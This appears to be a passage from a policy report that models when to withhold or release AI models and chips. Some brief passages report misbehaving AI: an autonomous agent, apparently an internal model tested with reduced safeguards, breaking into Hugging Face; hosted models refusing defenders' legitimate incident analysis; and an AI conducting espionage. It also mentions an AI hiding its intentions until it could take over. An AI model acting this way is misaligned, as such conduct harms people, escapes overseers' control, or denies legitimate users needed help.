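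Adoption in Acemoglu and Lensman's model is very gradual. It takes about 40 years to reach all sectors if the new technology improves by 2.6 per cent a year and the old one by 2 per cent, and almost 60 years if the new one improves by 3.8 per cent. Faster progress slows adoption because they assume that a more capable technology does more damage when people misuse it. A high growth rate also makes the distant future more valuable, so a short delay matters less. When the damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster progress speeds up adoption instead.

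These are examples, not forecasts, and Acemoglu and Lensman say that the true parameters are very uncertain. Much of the delay comes from assuming that the new technology starts out no better than the old one. With the slower growth rate, no sector adopts for about 18 years under their formula. If the new technology starts out 50 per cent better, about an eighth of the sectors adopt at once and the last one adopts after 29 years instead of 43. AI in 2026 already does some jobs far better than the software it replaces, so the 40-year figure is a poor guide to it.

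Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that society learns equally fast no matter how many sectors adopt the technology. They argue that people can recognise many misuses without widespread adoption, but acknowledge that society might learn more from early adoption. Gans (2024) examined that possibility in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* and found that it can reverse the advice.

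In Gans's model, a planner acting for society chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. The planner can discover harm only through use, and the chance of discovering it in the first period equals the extent of adoption. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period, that it does damage of 4 per period if AI is harmful, and that the planner does not discount the future.

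A planner who could learn nothing would adopt only if p, the probability that AI is harmful, were below 25 per cent, because the expected value of adoption is 1 − 4p. If the planner can learn and adoption is reversible, full adoption in the first period is still worth 1 − 4p in that period, but it also reveals whether AI is harmful. If it is, the planner stops. If not, which has probability 1 − p, the planner gains another 1. The total expected value is 2 − 5p, so full adoption is worthwhile if p is below 40 per cent. Between 25 and 40 per cent, the planner accepts an expected loss in the first period to learn whether AI is harmful.

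If adoption is irreversible, the planner has to keep whatever it has adopted even after discovering harm. Let x be the extent of adoption in the first period. The value of adopting x now, and everything later if no harm appears, has four parts:

x(1 − 4p) − 3px² + (1 − px) − 4p(1 − x)

The first part is the expected result of the first period. The second is the loss from being stuck with x in the second period after discovering harm. The last two are the gain from full adoption when no harm has appeared and the damage if harm existed but had not been discovered. The sum is greatest when x = (1 − p)/(6p), or at full adoption if that figure exceeds 1. The planner should adopt that much if the sum is positive.

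| Chance that AI is harmful | Best adoption now, with no learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100% | 100% | 67% |
| 27% | 0 | 100% | 45% |
| 35% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 45% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Irreversibility makes the optimistic planner in the first row more careful, as the precautionary argument predicts. But the planner in the second row, who would otherwise adopt nothing, should adopt nearly half, because adoption is the only way to learn. Gans contrasts this with "lab learning", in which tests reveal harm without any adoption. Lab learning is never a reason to speed up adoption, and if adoption is irreversible, it can be a reason to slow down.

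The models therefore leave open the empirical question of how much anyone can learn about AI before others have it. Gans thinks that laboratory tests work well where conditions of use resemble the test, as with medicines, and badly where people change their behaviour in response to the technology. In schools, for example, students may work less when a chatbot can write their essays, but they may also gain a personal tutor.

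How much can be learned about an advanced AI model before its release depends on the danger. A laboratory or government institute can measure how well an unreleased model finds software flaws, but it can learn much less about how many criminals would use the model or whether hospitals would patch their systems in time. Koh and Sanguanmoo allow for dangers that appear only after a technology has been in wide use for some time, so that neither a long small-scale test nor a quick large release would reveal them. They also note that delay, besides allowing learning, gives society time to build defences.

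Gans's argument for faster adoption supports hosted access much better than published weights. Hosted access matches the reversible case, and the provider learns by watching its customers. A developer that publishes weights takes a larger risk and learns less from it. It also cannot publish 45 per cent of a model's weights, and the closest equivalent is to publish a smaller or weaker model.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) proposes a procedure that fits between the two kinds of learning. A regulator decides whether a developer may release an algorithm immediately or must test it in a limited experiment. After an experiment, the regulator either allows public release or withdraws the algorithm. Like a hosted pilot, this procedure works only if the experiment is reversible.

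### Whom restriction delays

The models of adoption treat society as a single group that shares the gains and the harms. Commey divides the people a restriction delays into adversaries and defenders, and asks which group it delays longer. State agencies and organised criminals have several ways to get a substitute, but a small hospital or a volunteer who maintains free software usually doesn't. A restriction aimed at adversaries may therefore delay defenders longer.

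A restricted group's acquisition rate is the yearly rate at which it finds adequate substitutes, and its average wait is 1 divided by that rate. The rate for sophisticated adversaries is the 0.95 used earlier. Commey assumes 0.70 for defenders, and the rate for opportunistic attackers is close to zero.

| | Sophisticated adversaries | Defenders | Opportunistic attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for a substitute | 1.05 years | 1.43 years | Very long |
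| Chance of having one after a year | 61% | 50% | About 0 |
| Increase in that chance if the holder releases now | 39 points | 50 points | About 100 points |

Commey proves that restriction gives adversaries an advantage in access exactly when they obtain substitutes for the restricted model at a higher rate than defenders do. If ρ is the yearly discount rate, a group that obtains substitutes at rate λ has one for a share λ/(λ + ρ) of the discounted future. With Commey's ρ of 0.35, the share is 73 per cent for adversaries and 67 per cent for defenders. If both groups find the model equally useful, immediate release therefore adds more to the defenders' abilities than to the adversaries'.

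This result is about access, and Commey says it does not make release the better policy, because adversaries may gain more from each model. In one of Commey's examples, adversaries find substitutes four times as fast as defenders but gain five times as much from having the model, and release after one year still helps them more. The table also shows that release helps opportunists most, so the argument has to consider them as well as states and defenders.

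Commey then works out when broad release overtakes controlled access, meaning hosted or restricted use. Suppose first that sophisticated adversaries could never find a substitute. Release would then be worse by some amount. Divide that amount by the total harm that these adversaries would do with permanent access, and call the result θ. As their acquisition rate rises, controlled access prevents less of the harm and release catches up. In a simplified version where harm rises in proportion to capability, the two policies are equal at the rate:

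λ* = ρθ/(1 − θ)

Controlled access is better when adversaries find substitutes at a rate below λ*, and release is better above it. With ρ at 0.35 and θ at 0.5, λ* is 0.35, which means adversaries take nearly three years on average to find a substitute. With θ at 0.8, λ* is 1.4, which means they take about nine months. At the assumed rate of 0.95, release is better if θ is below 0.73. If θ is 1 or more, because opportunists would do great harm or the lasting losses are large, controlled access is better however quickly adversaries find substitutes. If θ is zero or negative, release is better from the start.

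Given this threshold, the common claim that a holder might as well publish once rivals are catching up also depends on θ being well below 1. Showing that requires an estimate of the harm from opportunists.

### Four policies under assumed inputs

Commey's fuller model compares controlled access with three forms of release. Under defender-first release, selected defenders get the model early and everyone else gets it after a set period. The other two publish the weights at once, either with safeguards or with few restrictions. Sophisticated users can remove the safeguards, but the safeguards still deter some opportunists.

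The defender-first policy does best in the baseline, with a head start of 1.72 years. Commey capped the head start at two years and warns against reading the 1.72 figure as a recommendation. To see how much the results depend on the assumptions, Commey varied thirteen of them together across 2,048 combinations, then repeated the exercise with wider ranges.

| Policy | Baseline score | Share of settings where it is best | Share with wider ranges |
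|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% | 33.4% |
| Head start for defenders, then release | −1.067 | 31.3% | 23.7% |
| Controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% | 32.3% |
| Open weights with few restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% | 10.6% |

The percentages are shares of points in a space whose boundaries Commey chose, not probabilities, and no one has measured the inputs. The boundaries greatly affect the result. Controlled access wins in 7.7 per cent of the settings when the ranges are narrow and in 32.3 per cent when they are wide, where it almost ties with safeguarded weights. Commey also fixed the ranking of the three release policies by their everyday benefits, and calls this the most consequential assumption in the model.

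The exercise does give a rough idea of which assumptions matter. Controlled access comes out best in 25.3 per cent of settings when adversaries are slowest, relative to defenders, to find substitutes, and in 12.9 per cent when they are fastest. It comes out best in 2.5 per cent when opportunistic misuse is mildest and in 38.2 per cent when it is worst. So in this model, the speed of adversaries matters less than the harm from opportunistic misuse, although public debate concentrates on adversaries.

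A case from July 2026 shows that restrictions can delay a defender. An autonomous AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, the site that hosts most open models. The company's responders asked commercial hosted models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, but the models refused because the requests contained real attack code. The responders finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model, on the company's own machines.

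Commey draws limited conclusions from this. Hugging Face did not name the providers that refused, and nobody tested how long the work would have taken with a cooperative hosted model. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal research model that it had been testing with reduced safeguards, so a company can withhold a model from everyone and still fail to contain it. Hugging Face recommended that hosted systems keep their safeguards and that defenders keep an approved model of their own as a fallback. The fallback model would remove the delay without requiring developers to publish their most capable models.

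### Head starts in practice

A head start protects people only if the chosen defenders finish their work before the adversary finds a substitute and before the general release. Let m be the yearly rate at which defenders put protection in place, λ the adversary's acquisition rate and τ the length of the head start. Commey gives the chance of success as:

m/(m + λ) × (1 − e^(−(m + λ)τ))

The first factor is the defenders' chance of winning the race if it had no time limit. Commey assumes that the defenders' rate, m, is 2.5 a year, which means they take about five months on average. If the adversary's rate, λ, is 0.95 and the head start is 1.72 years, the defenders' chance of success is 72 per cent. If m is 0.5, the chance falls to 32 per cent. If m is 0.5 and λ is 4, the chance is 11 per cent after a year, and a longer head start cannot raise it above one in nine.

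Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest public test of this idea. Anthropic gave selected companies early use of Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding software flaws, and also used the model to check free software. Unlike Commey's policy, the project keeps the model on Anthropic's own systems and includes no promise to publish the weights, but both involve a race to fix flaws before rivals catch up.

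The results for large partners look good. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that the latest release from the security company Palo Alto Networks included more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was finding and fixing flaws several times faster than before. Anthropic is describing its own programme, but one would expect large firms with security staff to be the first defenders to benefit.

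Open-source software has fared worse. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of which depend on a few maintainers. eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws* reports that Anthropic had by then told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, and they had patched 75. The count was low partly because of timing, since maintainers normally have 90 days before a flaw becomes public. Serious flaws took about two weeks to fix on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly.

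The security firm VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of flaws after five months and concluded that its figures did not match Anthropic's claims. The published data at that point covered only a small fraction of the findings, so the ledger is a poor guide to how fast maintainers work. VulnCheck still considered AI tools very valuable for finding flaws.

The May figures allow a crude comparison with Commey's assumption. If maintainers had had the full 90 days to patch all 530 flaws and had worked at a constant pace, m would be about 0.62, and a head start of 1.72 years would have a 37 per cent chance of success instead of 72 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because maintainers had had less than 90 days to patch many of the flaws and some fixes may not have been visible yet. The figures also exclude fixes that partners made to their own products. However, users remain exposed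 to a fixed flaw until they install the new version.

The record therefore suggests that a head start helps well-staffed companies quickly and the rest of the software world slowly, at least while people have to check and install each fix. Commey proposes tying general release to milestones, such as tested patches and protected systems, rather than to a date. That makes sense where the holder controls the timing, but open models trail the best closed ones by only four to seven months in hacking ability, so another developer's release may end the head start long before maintainers have worked through the list.

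## Where to set the threshold and when to switch

The two-period formula gives the lowest probability of danger at which a holder should withhold first, for a given remaining effect of denial, s. But s falls as rivals find substitutes, so the threshold changes over time. A control that made sense at the start can become a mistake even if the estimated probability of danger stays the same.

### Early or not at all

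This example uses the same numbers as before: a benefit b of 1 per period, a harm L of 20, no lasting cost of denial (φ = 0) and a release that nobody can recall. The threshold is then 1/(20s − 1). If s starts at 1 and falls at a rate of 0.5 a year, its half-life is about 17 months. Commey assumes a rate nearly twice as high.

| Years since rivals began looking for a substitute | Remaining effect of denial, s | Withhold if the probability of danger is above |
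|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 5.3% |
| 1 | 0.61 | 9.0% |
| 2 | 0.37 | 15.7% |
| 3 | 0.22 | 29% |
| 4 | 0.14 | 59% |
| More than 4.6 | Below 0.10 | No probability is high enough |

The threshold therefore rises while a holder waits for more evidence. If its estimate of the danger doubles from 4 per cent today to 8 per cent a year from now, the estimate will still fall short of the threshold. After 4.6 years, even certainty of the danger would not justify withholding. So withholding is worthwhile only if it starts early. The table makes late withholding look better than it is, because it assumes that the holder has released nothing in the meantime. A government that sells chips while it decides also loses whatever protection withholding them would have given.

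The same numbers can be used to calculate when to stop withholding. A holder that puts the danger at 15 per cent, and never revises that figure, should withhold at first and release after about 23 months. At 10 per cent it should release after 14 months, and at 30 per cent after about three years. Officials can justify lifting an old control once it no longer prevents much, even if they still think the technology is dangerous. They will face the accusation that they now think it is safe.

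The last date on which withholding can be worthwhile is ln(L/2b)/k years away, where k is the yearly rate of decay. This date grows only with the logarithm of the harm L, so doubling L adds one half-life, and a harm ten times as large moves the date from 4.6 years to 9.2. The rate of decay matters much more. The date is 2.4 years away at Commey's rate of 0.95 a year, and about nine months away at the rate implied by a four-month lag in open models. Chipmaking equipment with a five-year half-life would be worth withholding for more than 16 years.

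The rule has two qualifications. First, the timing starts over with each new model, so a developer that always withholds its newest model and publishes older ones can follow the formula without changing its policy. Second, because s can drop suddenly instead of declining smoothly, the right time to stop withholding a single capability is the day an adequate open model appears.

### Why a change of policy needs stronger evidence

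So far the holder has faced one threshold, but in practice it also has a policy in force, and changing that policy costs something. Dixit (1989), in *Entry and Exit Decisions under Uncertainty*, modelled a firm that can enter a market, leave it and come back, while the price of its product moves unpredictably. Under ordinary accounting, the firm should enter when the price covers its running costs plus interest on the cost of entry, and leave when the price falls below running costs minus interest on the cost of exit. Dixit showed that it should wait for a higher price before entering and accept a lower one before leaving, because either move gives up the chance to see what the price does next. Between Dixit's two prices, the firm should keep doing what it is already doing.

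Suppose that running costs are $1 a unit, the interest rate is 2.5 per cent, and leaving costs nothing. Dixit's equations then give these triggers:

| Cost of entry | Typical yearly movement in price | Enter above | Leave below |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | None | $1.10 | $1.00 |
| $4 | 10% | $1.47 | $0.77 |
| $0.40 | 10% | $1.17 | $0.87 |
| $4 | 20% | $1.78 | $0.66 |

Higher switching costs and a more volatile price both widen the gap. Even when the entry cost is a tenth as large, the gap is 30 cents, compared with one cent under ordinary accounting.

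For AI, the estimated probability of danger takes the place of the price, and the firm's two states become denial and diffusion. The switching band is the range of beliefs within which a holder should keep its current policy. Past sales create a band even if changing policy is free. Suppose that a government that has never sold chips can prevent half of the feared harm by withholding. After one period of sales, stopping would prevent 0.3 of it, and after two periods 0.2. Withholding now instead of a period later therefore prevents an extra 0.2 of L for the government that has never sold, and 0.1 of L for one that has sold for a single period. With L at 20 and b at 1, the government that withholds should start selling if it puts the probability of danger below 25 per cent, while the government that already sells should stop only if it puts it above 50 per cent. At 40 per cent, the first should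 keep withholding and the second should keep selling, even if they have the same evidence.

Now let each change of policy cost c, for broken contracts, new licensing staff or a fight in the legislature, and call the extra harm prevented by withholding now X. A government that stops selling today pays c, and pays it again if the technology proves safe and sales resume. A government that waits pays only if the danger is real. The same reasoning applies in reverse to a government that is thinking of lifting a control. The two edges of the band are:

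lift denial if p < b / (X + 2c)

start denial if p > (b + 2c) / (X + 2c)

If X is 4 for the government that withholds and 2 for the one that sells, and c is half a period's benefit, the lower edge moves from 25 to 20 per cent and the upper edge from 50 to 67 per cent.

The asymmetry between diffusion and denial also moves the edges of the band. In the extreme case of published weights, withholding the model prevents nothing, so no probability of danger justifies starting to withhold it. A holder that still has the weights to itself should release them only if the probability of danger is below 11 per cent (with s at 0.5 and no switching costs), so the band runs from 11 per cent to certainty. A lasting cost of denial instead raises both edges. In the chip example without switching costs, a φ of 0.5 raises them from 25 and 50 per cent to 33 and 60. As denial decays, X shrinks and both edges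 rise further. The irreversibility of diffusion is therefore a much better argument for keeping a control that already works than for imposing a new one on something already in circulation.

The band in Dixit's model widens with how far the price may move, not with how little the firm knows. A government therefore has good reason to keep its current policy if its estimate swings with every new test result, but little reason if it is very unsure and expects no news. Washington imposed its H20 ban and then dropped it without any obvious change in the evidence about AI, and so incurred the cost of switching twice.

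Inertia is not always right, however. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, applied similar methods to research projects with unpredictable outcomes and found that a firm may do best to abandon a project quickly as its prospects decline, sometimes while the firm still expects a profit. Denial resembles such a project in that a rival's breakthrough can end its usefulness at any time. Whether the result applies to export controls is an open question.

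### Points of no return

A biological invasion resembles the spread of AI more closely than a factory does, because the harm spreads while the government deliberates. Sims, Finnoff and Shogren (2016), in *Bioeconomics of invasive species*, calculated when a government should act against five species, using records of how fast each had spread. They compared permanent measures, such as releasing a predator, with ones the government can cancel and reimpose, such as a quarantine.

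If a measure against an invasive species is permanent and the species spreads slowly, the government should wait. For the Japanese beetle, the muskrat and two kinds of carp, it should wait until the invaded range has grown by 350 to 442 kilometres, and longer if the economic damage is uncertain. The cereal leaf beetle spreads about 87 kilometres a year, so the government should act at once, even with a permanent measure. If the government can cancel the measure, it should act at once against all five species, but usually more gently. Against bighead carp, a cancellable measure should slow the spread by about 11 per cent from the start, while a permanent one should slow it by about 22 per cent much later.

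AI resembles the cereal leaf beetle case because open models match closed ones within months. The results favour imposing a mild, adjustable restriction early, such as a period of hosted access only, over imposing a severe one after years of study.

Sims and Finnoff (2016), in *Opposing Irreversibilities and Tipping Point Uncertainty*, observe that sunk policy costs often affect the best decision more than irreversible damage does. In a seminar abstract of the same title, Sims lists political inflexibility among the things that make a policy irreversible, which fits the American satellite controls.

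Damage can also become irreversible before a policy to prevent it is worth the cost. Sims and Finnoff (2014), in *Opposing Irreversibilities in Environmental Policy*, studied Asian carp, which were moving up the Mississippi towards the Great Lakes, where nobody could eradicate them. The damage becomes irreversible at one degree of spread, and an expensive policy becomes worthwhile at another. The government can prevent the damage only if the policy becomes worthwhile first. Otherwise, even a government that weighs costs and benefits correctly will act too late. For a dangerous AI capability, the point of no return is the release of an adequate open model. Officials can act before that release if they make denial less costly to start and easier to cancel, because it then becomes worthwhile at a lower probability of danger.

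Some standard models overstate the value of waiting. Many studies of pests and diseases assume that an infection can grow without limit. In *What a difference a stochastic process makes*, Dangerfield, Whalley and colleagues cap infection at the number of trees available to infect. They found that models without this limit overvalue the option to treat later, and can imply that a fast or very unpredictable disease should never be treated. Denial has a similar limit, because only so many groups would misuse a given capability. Once most of them have a substitute, a later control can prevent little misuse.

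### Triggers that fire in time

After the technology crosses a threshold, its holder needs time to notice, decide what to do and put the decision into effect. If a capability grows by g a month and these steps take D months in total, a holder that wants its decision to take effect at level X has to set the threshold at X − gD.

A trigger tied to published models can go off too late. On Moonshot's hacking test, Kimi K3 scored 33 per cent in July 2026 and K3.1 Pro scored 81 per cent in October, a rise of about 15 points a month. A government that wanted to prevent the publication of any model scoring above 80, and needed two months to react, would have set its trigger at about 50. Moonshot released no model that scored near 50, so the trigger would not have gone off until K3.1 Pro was already public. The holder therefore has to test models before publishing them, in the form that an attacker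 would use. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) recommends measuring what a well-resourced downloader could get out of the weights through further training, and repeating the tests whenever the training data, methods, tools or form of release change.

The time between a public launch and the release of weights is usually short. Of the five releases Commey lists, Llama 3.1, DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss came out with their weights on the day of the announcement, K3's weights followed after 11 days, and those of the largest GPT-2 after 264. The British and American institutes published their joint assessment of K3 a week after its launch, four days before its weights were due. That is fast for a government, but neither institute had the power to stop a Chinese company from releasing the weights.

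Hosted access allows a much faster response. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person, including foreigners living in the United States. According to *Sovereign by necessity?*, the company could not quickly tell foreign users from domestic ones, so it switched the models off for everyone. The government exempted some users on 26 June, and the more widely available model returned on 1 July. The cutoff took effect almost at once and ended within weeks. It was also blunt, leaving businesses and government offices in allied countries without access, warning or compensation.

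For chips, noticing a problem is the slow step. Export controls rely on someone being able to check what buyers do with the chips and detect diversion through third countries, but they provide no means of doing either (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026). *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines methods that could be in place in about a year for checking where chips are, who uses them and for what. That delay affects the threshold as well as the trigger, because a control chosen today that starts to work in a year should be judged against roughly next year's threshold, which is 9 per cent in the table above rather than 5.3.

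Early triggers also go off for technologies that would never have become dangerous, so it makes sense to attach them to responses that are easy to cancel, such as a few more weeks of testing, and to save expensive responses for stronger evidence. Late detection tends to require expensive responses. Dangerfield and colleagues describe a study in which natural predators were enough to control a pest if the authorities found it promptly, but a delay made a costlier combination of methods necessary.

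### Waiting for a small disaster

Some people who expect serious misuse of AI would still not restrict open weights yet. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that democracies hate preparing for a threat but react strongly, perhaps too strongly, once it has hurt someone. Campaigning for early restrictions therefore uses up a lot of political goodwill and usually fails, so Alexander would do it only where waiting for the first small disaster would be too late. He thinks this is true of a takeover by a superintelligent AI, which would hide its intentions until it could win, but not of criminal use of open weights. He expects that hackers will do billions of dollars' worth of damage, and that governments will respond by banning open weights long before the internet collapses.

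Alexander applies the same reasoning to biological attacks, arguing that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective. Most past attempts by non-state groups killed nobody. On this argument, an attack by post that would have killed one person will kill two, and the government will then panic and ban everything. The best objection, which Alexander also raises, is that such attacks are so rare, and AI improves so fast, that nobody may attempt one between the doubling and the thousandfold increase. The reply is that better tools should make attempts more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone will probably alarm people enough.

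In terms of the switching band, Alexander argues that a ban is very hard to start today and will be much easier after a disaster. That is plausible, and it can justify waiting even for someone who thinks the danger is real. But a ban after the disaster would stop only later models, and everything already published would stay in circulation. The argument therefore works if the danger grows only a little between releases and in the time a government needs to react.

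Suppose a disaster involves the best open model available, the government needs a year to trace the cause and enforce a ban, and a better open model is released every three months. Four more models will be out before the ban takes effect. If each is m times as dangerous as the one before, the newest model left in circulation will be m⁴ times as dangerous as the one involved in the disaster.

| Each release is more dangerous by a factor of | Danger left after the ban, relative to the first disaster |
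|---|---|
| 1.2 | 2 times |
| 2 | 16 times |
| 5 | 625 times |

Going from twice as effective to a thousand times as effective is a 500-fold increase. Four releases produce that increase only if each one multiplies the danger by about 4.7. If the danger only doubles each time, Alexander is right that the government will act well before the worst case, but the danger after four releases would still be 16 times that of the event that shocked the government.

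The evidence on step size is mixed. On the institutes' test of browser flaws, K3 raised the record for open models only from 24 to 32 per cent, but its successor more than doubled K3's score on Moonshot's own test. Particular skills can also appear abruptly. K3 never managed to run its own code in the browser, so an open model that caught up with the best closed ones would give open models a working attack tool in a single release. These scores don't measure harm, and nobody has comparable figures for biological weapons.

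Reaction time is easier to judge. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed an espionage campaign in which its AI did most of the hacking, and *Sovereign by necessity?* counts seven months from that disclosure to the order of June 2026. The interval is only a loose guide, because the order was reportedly a response mainly to the skill of a newer model. The order also concerned hosted models, which a company can switch off. A ban on open weights would take longer to have an effect, because the leading open-weight models come from China.

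Attribution is another difficulty, because a small disaster prompts a ban on open weights only if people know that open weights caused it, and a developer cannot see what downloaders do with its model. Waiting still looks safest for hacking, since attacks are frequent, victims notice many of them, and defenders can repair the flaws. But pathogen attacks may be so rare that the first one is already a large disaster.

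### Staged access, caps, review dates and expiry

A holder that accepts some version of these thresholds has to write them into a policy that officials or managers will follow. The policy designs in common use differ most in what happens if nobody acts.

| Design | If nobody acts | Where it fits best | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged access | Access stays at the current stage | Models | A rival may publish first |
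| Volume cap | Trade continues up to the cap | Chips and rented computing | Buyers can pool their shares |
| Review date | The control continues | Any control that someone can still lift | Officials may simply confirm the existing policy |
| Automatic expiry | The control ends | Chips and hosted access | The control may lapse by accident |

Staged access lets a holder learn before it takes the irreversible step. Tse and colleagues, from the Beijing organisation Concordia AI and the developer Z.ai, sort open models into green, yellow and red zones. A green model can go straight to full release. A yellow one is first limited to vetted researchers, approved users or a hosted service, and a red one stays unpublished. They want lower danger thresholds for open weights than for hosted models, which agrees with the two-period formula, but they give no numbers and leave the level to overall judgement.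 Their example is Z.ai's GLM-5.3. Security partners tested it in controlled settings, other users then got hosted access, and the company published the weights once it had finished its safety evaluations. Özcan and colleagues similarly want openness to depend on demonstrated safety and the context of use.

The order in which people get access may matter as much as the decision to release. Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, note that the safety policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind set thresholds for whether to deploy a model but give little guidance on timing. They model a race in which a defender must find a flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and wait for users to install it, while an attacker needs only to find the flaw and exploit it, or to work backwards from the patch. Giving both sides a new AI model at once does not help the defender and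 can make things worse, but giving it to defenders first does help and, in the range of cases they examined, is also the laboratory's best choice. Mozilla, for instance, used Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release.

The result depends on the attacker staying a generation behind throughout the head start, which Commey does not assume. The figures for how much each model helps either side also come from a panel of language models acting as experts.

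Volume caps limit how much a holder can regret selling. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes capping the number of chips any one buyer can purchase. Caps work best where small quantities are useful but harmless. A buyer limited to 1,000 H100s would need about three and a half years to train the largest Llama 3 model, but could serve many customers in the meantime. Ten buyers who pooled their chips could train it in about four months. The American cap on H200 sales to China is not tied to what the buyer could do with the chips.

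Scheduled reviews catch gradual change, which single decisions tend to miss. Tse and colleagues warn that small increases in risk, each acceptable by itself, can add up over successive releases, and they want developers to review their thresholds periodically. Commey would reopen a decision after certain events: new foreign weights, a large fall in the cost of running models, evidence that users have removed the safeguards, or a failure to deploy promised protections. Events are the better trigger when s collapses suddenly, and scheduled dates are better when it declines slowly. A reasonable minimum is about one review per half-life, which means every 17 months at the decay rate used above, but every three months for a model that open rivals will match in four months.

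If controls expire automatically, officials must act to keep them rather than to remove them. This helps most against the political inertia that kept satellites on the munitions list. With the numbers used here, the decay calculation suggests that a control imposed by a government that puts the danger at 15 per cent should expire after just under two years unless new evidence justifies renewing it.

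Very short licence terms also do harm. Pindyck argues that stability and credibility may encourage irreversible investment more than tax incentives or interest rates do. A foreign company planning a data centre can't rely on a licence regime that may change every six months, and may buy from a supplier it considers more predictable. A fixed term of two or three years, with published conditions for renewal, makes it easier for the company to plan.

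Automatic expiry suits controls on chips and hosted access, because a government that lets a control lapse by accident can reimpose it after losing a few months. It does not suit model weights, because publishing them is irreversible. A developer that announces a publication date in advance has set an expiry date on its decision to withhold the weights. If testers find a problem in the last week, it must either break its promise or publish anyway. Moonshot faced this choice with K3 and published on schedule.

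### More than one supplier

All these designs assume that the holder's decision determines whether others get the technology. If several suppliers have it, one supplier's restraint preserves nothing once another releases it. Sims and colleagues call the spread of invasive species a weak-link risk, because the least careful protector determines the risk to everyone.

Suppose that five developers have equivalent models and that each of the other four independently has a 20 per cent chance of publishing during the period. The chance that none of them publishes is 0.8⁴, or 41 per cent. A developer whose restraint would prevent half of the harm if none of the others published can therefore expect to prevent only about a fifth of it, and its threshold for withholding rises from 11 to 32 per cent. If the five could make a binding agreement to withhold, the threshold would return to 11 per cent.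 When the probability of harm is between 11 and 32 per cent, each developer acting alone should publish, although all five would do better to withhold together. Developers that recognise this are more likely to publish, so the 20 per cent estimate is too low.

When the most feared adversary already has a substitute, Commey compares what is left. Release is then better if:

Δb + Δh − Δm > ρΔI

Here Δb is the yearly gain in everyday benefits from release, Δh the yearly harm that defenders prevent with the model, Δm the yearly harm from added misuse by opportunists, ρ the discount rate, and ΔI the one-time loss because nobody can recall the copies. Commey's baseline inputs give Δb = 0.26, Δm = 0.21 and ρΔI = 0.13. Release is therefore better if defenders prevent more than about 0.08 of harm a year, which is much less than the 0.62 that opportunists would cause if the weights came without safeguards.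 The inputs are assumptions, but the comparison shows that a rival's possession of the technology does not settle the matter by itself, because opportunists and defenders may still depend on what this supplier does.

The number of suppliers varies along the chain. Several American and Chinese companies publish strong open models, three companies make nearly all the high-bandwidth memory, and ASML alone sells EUV machines. The Dutch government can therefore preserve the option to withhold EUV machines by itself, while no single developer can do the same for strong open models. If one supplier holds back, its customers may also turn to the others. *Sovereign by necessity?* cites the June 2026 order as a reason for other countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge, and the most capable of those models are Chinese.

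Suppliers can restore the value of restraint by agreeing to it, if each can tell whether the others comply. Avellar and Grunewald think their methods of checking chip exports could also help monitor future international agreements on AI. A developer that breaks an agreement by publishing weights does so in public, but the others can do nothing about that model. A country that secretly ships extra chips may escape notice for a year, but once the others find out, they can still respond before the buyer has had most of the use of the chips.
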